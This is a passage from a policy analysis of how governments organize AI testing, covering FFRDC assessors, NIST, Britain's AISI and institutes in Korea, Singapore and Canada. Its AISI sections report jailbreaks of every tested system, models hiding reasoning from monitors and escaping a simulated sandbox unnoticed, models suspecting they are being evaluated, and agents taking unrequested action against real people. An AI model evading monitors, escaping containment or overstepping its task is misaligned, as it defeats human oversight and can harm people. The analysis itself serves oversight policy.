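The federation acknowledges that critics have accused existing FFRDCs of mission creep, or gradually taking on work outside their original purpose. The National AI Laboratory would be especially prone to this because its mission would be so broad from the start. Besides studying AI, it would advise on export controls, support trade negotiations, update purchasing guidelines for federal agencies and help train workers. A trade official who needs an answer before a meeting next week will usually get more attention than a scientist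 studying deception in models, so urgent work could crowd out the research that was supposed to attract talent.

Some of these tasks also conflict. The laboratory would look for security flaws in American models while providing expertise to help sell those models abroad. A foreign buyer might doubt a clean report from an institution with both jobs. DOE's experience also suggests that a sponsor can respond to poor management with detailed controls that remove the flexibility the laboratory was meant to provide. Limiting the mission to research and evaluation would reduce all these risks.

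Contract renewal is the other weak point. The federation notes earlier concerns that agencies renew FFRDC contracts without much transparency or a proper look at alternatives. Replacing the operator of an AI laboratory could be even harder than replacing the operator of a physics laboratory. After five years, the operator would hold the testing software and the relationships with developers, and few rivals would have comparable experience. Commerce could protect itself by owning the software and data, signing the access agreements with developers itself, and paying for an outside review well before each renewal.

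### Existing centers as independent assessors

A second proposal from the same think tank would avoid the founding delay by using existing FFRDCs. The memo, which appears with the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), concerns the NSA's classified testing under Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director both helps set the benchmark and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. A wrong decision could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without safeguards. Developers also cannot tell whether the agency treats them all alike, so they have less reason to volunteer.

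The memo names four possible assessors: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. All four have cleared staff and secure facilities. A test would work as follows:

1. The agencies in the executive order write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department orders a test from one of the centers. The developer gives the center access directly.
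3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and keeps complete logs.
4. It reports whether the model exceeds the threshold on each standard, falls short of it, or leaves the question undetermined.
5. The NSA's director makes the final decision with the report in hand.

This division of labor resembles the one in FedRAMP, the program for approving cloud services for government use. Independent assessors examine a service's security, and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

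The memo suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centers would run 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, so each would cost very roughly $1.5 million. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years of FFRDC work that Congress allows the Defense Department. The memo describes these as general estimates, because the department does not publish how it divides its allowance.

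The centers would be well insulated from AI companies, which could not pay them, but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors these centers and includes the NSA, which sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A center may hesitate to contradict the customers it depends on. Still, a written report with full logs would give inspectors and cleared members of Congress something to check, and a director who overruled it would have to do so on the record.

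The memo's plan could be too slow, because the review lasts at most 30 days and the Defense Department would issue a new order for each test. A standing order covering a year's evaluations would be faster. The memo also dismisses GAO's warnings about mission creep and noncompetitive contracts as problems of governance and cost that do not significantly reduce the centers' technical ability. That may be right for a small program, but it is less reassuring for one that expands.

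The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This criticism of private assessors applies less to FFRDCs, which would not have to start from scratch or compete for developers' business.

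The federation rejects the Software Engineering Institute for AI evaluation in one proposal and recruits it in the other, so the two proposals are in some tension. They are compatible if the institute tests only for military and cyber dangers. But if the four centers did this work well, Commerce would find it harder to show that no existing source could meet its needs.

### A larger NIST center

The simplest alternative to a new laboratory is to give the NIST center more money. According to IFP, the center's $15 million operating budget consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. A "limited" center at $26 million a year could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. An "equipped" one at $84 million could test more models more often, work more with industry and the intelligence agencies, and take a leading role in international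 standards. The administration's request for 2027 would pay for little more than the limited version.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* goes further, proposing an enlarged center that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Its 80 to 150 technical staff would study alignment as well as test models. Much of the center's security would depend on a small data center with no outside connection, built to withstand attacks by foreign states. Testers could examine a model's weights there using perhaps 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

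Like a new laboratory, this center would need more than 18 months to reach full capacity. But its existing staff could keep testing models in the meantime, and each new employee could start work on arrival. The plan would make the center's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, who could contact the National Security Council directly in emergencies. This would bring the center even closer to the White House officials who have reportedly limited its publications.

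A larger center's ability to hire well depends more on Congress than on the center's legal form. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Congress routinely creates special hiring powers, often in a sentence or two, and often lets the agency set its own pay. One such law allowed the State Department to appoint up to 25 people to cyber positions. Congress would have to fund a new laboratory anyway, and could use the same bill to exempt the NIST center's researchers from the pay ceiling. The pay gap is therefore a good reason to change the pay rules, but is not enough by itself to justify hiring a contractor.

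The center is also trying to recruit under the present rules. ExecutiveGov reported in June 2026 that the center was looking for AI experts and had offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, where candidates from AI companies would not have to move. That same month, the House Science Committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

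### A foundation to support NIST

Private donors could help pay for some things that appropriations do not cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* proposes a nonprofit similar to the CDC Foundation, which raises money for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate* describes the EPIC Act, a bill to create such a foundation. According to the text from Senator Coons's office, the foundation could support research on benchmarks, improve NIST's facilities, and provide fellowships, stipends and health insurance to people who work with the agency.

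Other federal agencies already have foundations like the one proposed for NIST. AIP counted 12 in 2024, when a House committee considered an earlier version of the bill. They have independent leaders, and many report raising hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A NIST foundation could bring a university researcher to the center for a year much faster than the civil service could hire one.

But the federation itself doubts that a foundation could sustain large-scale technical work, since donors can lose interest. Another problem is that the richest donors likely to care about AI testing include the companies being tested. If OpenAI paid for fellowships at the center, a fellow who evaluated OpenAI's next model would have a conflict of interest. The foundation could accept such gifts for training or general research but refuse them for evaluation.

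### A reserve of experts for emergencies

An AI emergency could require far more specialists than any center employs. In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI proposed a National AI Reserve Corps of experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and FFRDCs whom the government could call up within days. The institute judged that permanently employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much and probably exceed existing pay limits. Their knowledge could also go out of date after they left frontier AI companies.

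The main reason to prepare reservists in advance is speed. Even the government's faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take longer. Reservists would get clearances before any crisis, train together perhaps twice a year, and keep their normal jobs. Under the rules for temporary government employees, they could serve up to 130 days a year.

The institute compared four hosts and found a drawback in each. The White House has prestige, but a new president could drop the program. DOE has the scientists but does not specialize in emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security specializes in emergencies, but several researchers at AI companies said they and their peers would be less willing to work for it. The NIST center understands AI talent but is small and has little experience with crises.

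Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage. The best people to investigate a misbehaving model may work for its developer or for a competitor. The institute wants employers to top up reservists' government pay as far as the law allows, so a company could be paying someone who is investigating its product. Information barriers would help, as would a rule that reservists may advise on an inquiry into their employer's model but not lead it. A company in a crisis may also refuse to release its experts when everyone needs them.

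The government could get part of the same benefit through contracts. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, signs contracts for goods and services before a disaster so that it can get them immediately when one happens. An agency could put AI specialists on retainer or add emergency clauses to its existing research contracts. These arrangements would not support years of alignment research, but they would suit a crisis like the one at Hugging Face better than a new laboratory with a five-year plan.

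### An endowed institute outside government

The proposal furthest from a government laboratory is a private institute that would take no government money. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten 2026) calls for a $250 million endowment, which would yield about $12 million a year. AI companies could fund the endowment through an irrevocable trust but would have no seats on the board. Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, wants the institute far from Washington so that its scholars have less contact with the people whose decisions they study.

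The institute would have ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers, and would host 20 to 30 visitors a year. It would study questions such as whether companies' safety rules change their behavior and when regulation does more harm than good. It is inspired by the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence without needing access to nuclear materials. Similarly, the institute would not need access to unreleased models and would not test them.

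Wallsten rejects government hosts because they are politically fragile, and cites the US AI Safety Institute as one that the government "dismantled and repurposed." That overstates what happened, given how much testing the center it became has done since. The paper's case against universities and industry-funded bodies is more persuasive. Oxford closed its influential Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though outside funding was available, and bodies that depend on continuing gifts from industry tend to settle for findings that everyone can accept. An endowment deals with both problems, although the founders would still choose the first board and could shape the institute for years.

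Wallsten also considers whether it would be better to adapt existing institutions than to create a new one, since AI may not present one well-defined problem as nuclear war did. Wallsten suggests that the founders redesign or abandon the institute if its research has not influenced any policy or company decision after five years.

Each scholar would cost $200,000 to $300,000 including benefits, less than IFP allows for a technical employee at the NIST center. Wallsten is counting on independence and interesting colleagues to attract first-rate people without industry pay, much as the federation hopes public purpose and freedom to publish will. This is more likely to work for an institute of fourteen theorists than for a laboratory that evaluates frontier models. Such a laboratory needs dozens of engineers whom AI companies are also trying to hire, and it has to ask those companies for access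 to their models.

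## Britain's institute inside a ministry, and institutes in research bodies abroad

The plans for a new American laboratory rest on the assumption that a government department cannot recruit AI researchers or work quickly enough. Britain has tested that assumption since 2023 by building a research team inside a ministry and relaxing some civil service rules for it. By mid-2026 the team had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026).

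### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and gave it an initial £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. That November, as Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on February 14, 2025.

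AISI has never been a separate legal entity. It began as part of DSIT, so ministers decided its purpose and the department funded it from its own budget. Its staff are civil servants, along with some people on loan from other organizations. It resembles the NIST center much more than an American national laboratory.

A prime minister can also move AISI without a new law. Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists AISI among the responsibilities going to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found it hard to see why Burnham dismantled DSIT. It warned that such reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and create uncertainty for civil servants and research institutions.

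AISI continued testing after the announcement. On October 12, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

The move also brought AISI closer to the prime minister. Burnham created a separate AI Taskforce to run the government's AI strategy and make the most of AI's benefits for growth. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the taskforce's security adviser. Her dual role gives AISI's evidence a short route to decision-makers. But it also means that a senior figure at the testing body now advises a team that wants Britain to adopt AI quickly, which is close to what critics feared when officials at the NIST center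 were reported to be moving to the White House.

### The rules Britain relaxed

The British civil service normally has to fill jobs through fair and open competition, and an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces this rule. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution.

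The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission tried a new exemption, the "class approval," which let AISI hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still went through several technical and behavioral interviews. AISI reported regularly on how it used the exemption, and the Commission published the more senior appointments. After the pilot went well, the Commission let DSIT make more appointments this way and offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

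This resembles the Lab Commission's 2015 recommendation that DOE give more freedom to laboratories that earned its trust, except that Britain did it for a regular department, without a contractor. The British regulator did not say how long AISI's hiring now takes, so it is unclear how close AISI came to the one-week standard.

A drawback of the exemption is that it covers people hired for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing and head of alignment, both with approval for 24 months. A two-year post suits someone on leave from a company or university, but it is a poor fit for research that may take a decade, unless AISI can find permanent posts for the people it most wants to keep.

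AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality requirements. Security vetting makes this less useful for secret work. The common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from abroad could therefore study alignment immediately but might wait years to see intelligence about foreign hackers.

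AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the basic salary, and the allowance makes up about half of total pay. The table comes from AISI's job advertisement *Research Scientist*.

| Level | Basic salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |

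Most of AISI's technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The employer also pays 28.97% of basic salary into a pension, which is worth nearly £20,000 a year at level 6. At about $1.30 to the pound, the top of that salary range is roughly $190,000, slightly less than the American federal pay ceiling, so NIST could legally match the salaries AISI has used to build its team.

British salaries are generally lower than American ones, so the same money hires more researchers in London than in San Francisco. But several leading AI companies recruit in London and pay much more than AISI does. AISI's growth is therefore some evidence that good researchers will accept less money for interesting public work, an assumption on which the proposed National AI Laboratory also depends. The evidence would be stronger with figures on how many of them stay. AISI's technical allowance has evidently not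 solved the pay problem for senior staff, since AISI has advertised for someone to work on pay and said that success in the job would include "improved clarity and momentum on senior pay and technical allowance issues."

### Money and computers

AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, which is consistent with the Associated Press's estimate that its budget is about eight times the NIST center's. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, the latest Budget allocated another £500 million to a group of programs that includes testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will receive only part of that, and the government did not say how much.

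AISI has priority access to public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. These machines are useful for experiments on models whose weights researchers can download. Closed models usually run on their developers' computers, so how thoroughly they can be tested depends more on how many attempts the tester can pay for.

The number of attempts in a test can change the result. In July 2026 AISI warned that a low-budget test may underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An institute with a small budget could therefore run a sound test and still conclude that a model is safer than it is.

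### What the testing has found

AISI tests models before and after release, under access agreements with the major developers. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which researchers elsewhere use for their own evaluations. Its technical team was still small when it released the software. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from spring 2024, counted just over 30 researchers and announced an office in San Francisco.

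In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which combined two years of results. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report's subjects include cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence on people. AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but doing so was becoming harder. Finding a "universal jailbreak," a general way around a model's safety rules, took minutes on one generation of models and several hours on the next, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls a roughly 40-fold improvement.

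That is progress, but a determined attacker can spare several hours. The results also varied between companies, so a strong safeguard on one model does little to stop someone who can switch to another.

The trend in hacking ability was worse. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about tests that AISI had published in May 2026. The length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). A tester can find such a trend only by running comparable tests on many models over several years, which requires steady access and a team that stays together.

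### Grants for alignment research

AISI funds outside alignment research through the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the project had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen about 60 proposals to fund. Its other backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Grants let a ministry support long-term research without employing the researchers. A mathematician can stay at a university, publish freely and avoid civil service pay. But AI companies now help fund research through AISI, which also tests their models. This is less risky than if the companies paid for the tests, because an unflattering result would not directly affect a mathematician's grant. AISI would still be safer separating the staff who raise this money from those who evaluate the donors' models.

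### The persuasion experiments

One of AISI's largest studies of 2026 tested whether AI is better than skilled human persuaders at changing people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg, who leads AISI's work on persuasion while completing a doctorate at Oxford, conducted it with colleagues from both institutions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose the most striking result afterwards.

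The AI systems competed against people ranging from untrained members of the public to debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is the strongest evidence because donating costs people money, whereas they can say an argument was convincing without meaning it.

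The title of the June version claimed that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. In November, Hackenburg and colleagues added the words "in text-based dialogue," which made the claim more accurate. Canvassers usually work face to face or by telephone. A written chat takes away their voice and presence, and it suits a model that can produce a well-organized reply in seconds. But much political argument and fundraising already happens in writing, so the finding still matters in practice.

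This research needed a team that had studied the subject for years and money for thousands of participants, but no nuclear secrets or isolated computers. A university could have done it, and Oxford researchers helped. AISI contributed by making persuasion research part of a permanent government program, at a scale few university departments could afford.

### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

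AISI's December report depended much more on privileged access. Companies increasingly use AI agents for long tasks and have a second AI model monitor them. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and often the reasoning it writes before acting, and can block anything that looks dangerous. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses pre-release tests of models to examine whether this safeguard is getting weaker.

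AISI had predicted in May that agents would become harder to monitor, in a report based partly on 25 interviews with experts. The new measurements confirmed much of that prediction. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. The figures below come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

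In one experiment, researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning will miss any plan the agent can work out without writing it down.

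Another experiment tested whether models could leave a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The experiment does not show how often models would hide their reasoning without being told to.

In the third, AISI told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor could see only the agents' actions. In the sandbox with the weakest defenses, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs.

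The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI also tested the model with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated series of actions. The experiment measures what the model can do when told to escape, not how likely it is to try in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

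AISI reported that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This affects every institution that tests models, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Testers then have to make their environments more realistic, which costs more and can be dangerous.

The report also shows how much a government tester can publish while protecting its access. AISI named Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra and published unflattering results for both. But it identified the newest model in the study, which had an unnoticed escape rate of 32%, only by the code name DERWENT, and did not reveal its developer. Outsiders can therefore follow the industry trend but cannot hold DERWENT's developer to account.

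### An accident during AISI's own tests

In the summer of 2026, AISI gave agents internet access during an evaluation of their hacking ability, because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests.

AISI had resumed most of its testing by October 1. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and changes to test design. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

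The accident is the best argument from Britain for using a national laboratory, where the agents could have run on an isolated computer. AISI added live monitoring only after the harm occurred, but it published an account of its failure and fixed the main weaknesses within about two months. A regular agency can also build an isolated test site, and one American proposal would have an enlarged NIST center do so.

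### Goodwill instead of legal power

AISI's most serious weakness is that companies do not have to give it anything. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government minister told Parliament that AISI has early access because developers respect it. Relying on this respect has worked well so far, since AISI has agreements with the major developers. Narayan also said in March 2026 that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities in companies' models, so the companies benefit from cooperating.

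Companies can stop cooperating with AISI, however. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. The MPs praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, the reporting of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop a dangerous release.

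Twelve days after the report came out, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, raised a related problem with Burnham. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript he published, he complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI in its safety work. An evaluator who depends on a company for information may have to let that company decide what the public can read.

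The government has moved toward legislation without committing to it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, asked in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne only that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. In October the government began exploring changes to a cybersecurity bill that would cover serious AI incidents and near misses. On November 30 Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. As of early December 2026, none of this obliged a developer to hand over a model.

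A British law would also have limited reach. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and Britain could threaten to bar their models from its market but could not easily seize them. A company might release its models late in Britain, or not at all. American legislation would be more effective, which is one reason Burnham wants an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies.

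### No statute, and a narrower mission

AISI also has no law that defines its purpose or protects it. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn it into an independent regulator and argues that the government has already promised to give it a statutory basis. A statute could guarantee AISI's existence, its budget process and its right to publish without giving it any power to punish companies. This would probably preserve more of the developers' trust than making AISI a regulator would.

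A statute protects an institution less in Britain than in the United States, however, because a British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and can change a law if it is determined to. Legal independence also does not prevent conflicts of interest. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science, has its own statute, but in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked how its chair, Matt Clifford, could keep that position after accepting a global lobbying role at Anthropic.

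The institute's renaming in 2025 is the clearest example of what ministers can do without a statute. They replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said that the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Critics objected that this neglected harms AI was already causing, such as when a biased system helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

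The criticism is fair on bias, which is not among the subjects the government highlighted in the trends report. But AISI has not become a unit that works only on military and criminal matters. Since the name change it has set up a large alignment fund, studied political persuasion and measured whether people can keep control of AI agents, and several of these subjects fit the old name better than the new one.

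AISI has also been able to give unwelcome warnings. On November 29, 2026, its directors wrote to Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed how uncertain this was. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the directors found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs and asked AISI to publish it, but a prime minister who disliked the message could have kept it private.

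### Korea, Singapore and Canada

Other governments have placed their institutes in research bodies, which have some of the independence that supporters of the American laboratories want.

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded research organization. ETRI's researchers are not civil servants, so this is the closest foreign equivalent to giving the work to an American national laboratory. Korea has also gone further than Britain in law, because its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the science ministry a legal basis for operating a safety institute.

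In May 2024 Singapore chose an existing center, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The center had started in 2022 with S$50 million for research on subjects such as sharing data without exposing private information. Being in a university makes it easy for the center to employ academics and publish, but it has many subjects to study besides frontier models.

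The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which began in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years, belongs to the federal industry department but divides its research between two other organizations. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that connects scientists across many universities, runs a program of research that the scientists choose. The National Research Council, the government's main research body, handles projects that the government requests. This separates long-term research from urgent official questions, so scientists are less likely to have to set aside their own work for a minister's request.

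Much of these institutes' best-known work is joint. In 2025 all three joined Britain and several other governments in testing two models in ten languages, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. An institute in Seoul or Singapore is well placed to notice when a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Korean or Malay. A later joint exercise tested whether AI agents leak private information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Canada's program has also funded university researchers and contributed to Britain's alignment fund.

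None of the three has published anything comparable to AISI's series of tests on unreleased frontier models. Developers have less reason to give a model to a small institute in a country where they do little of their research, and each additional tester increases the risk that the model is stolen.

### How much does legal form explain?

Legal form explains little of the difference between these institutes. AISI and the NIST center have similar legal forms, and both depend on voluntary access. Yet AISI has many more researchers and publishes results on the leading American models, while the NIST center has reportedly had to stop publishing such results.

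Money is the most obvious cause. Canada's C$10 million a year is about US$7 million, less than a tenth of AISI's budget and somewhat less than the NIST center's. Employing researchers through a university or research council cannot make up for that gap when a single thorough evaluation requires many expensive attempts. AISI also had a head start, because its taskforce was hiring more than a year before the other countries' institutes opened.

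Political backing probably explains the difference in publication. Sunak founded the British institute, his Labour successor kept it under a new name, and Burnham gave it a public role in his plans for the G20, so both parties have a stake in it. The NIST center had to prove its usefulness to a president who had not founded it. Both institutions answer to politicians, but British politicians have so far wanted their testers to report publicly.

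AISI's institutional form has had more effect on the details. The exemption from open competition made hiring easier, but AISI could lose some of its most experienced people under the exemption's two-year limit. Because AISI is inside the government, the National Cyber Security Centre helped it quickly after its accident, and a reorganization designed for other purposes moved it to a different department.

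An American agency could copy most of the British arrangement. Congress could let the NIST center skip parts of the usual hiring process, and the center's pay ceiling is already about as high as AISI's top offers. The financing would be harder to copy. A British government with a majority can plan spending for several years and expect Parliament to approve it, while an American agency needs a yearly vote from a Congress that may disagree with the president. The need for steady funding is therefore a better argument for special treatment of AI testing in the United States than in Britain, but moving the work to a DOE laboratory would leave it dependent on the same yearly vote.
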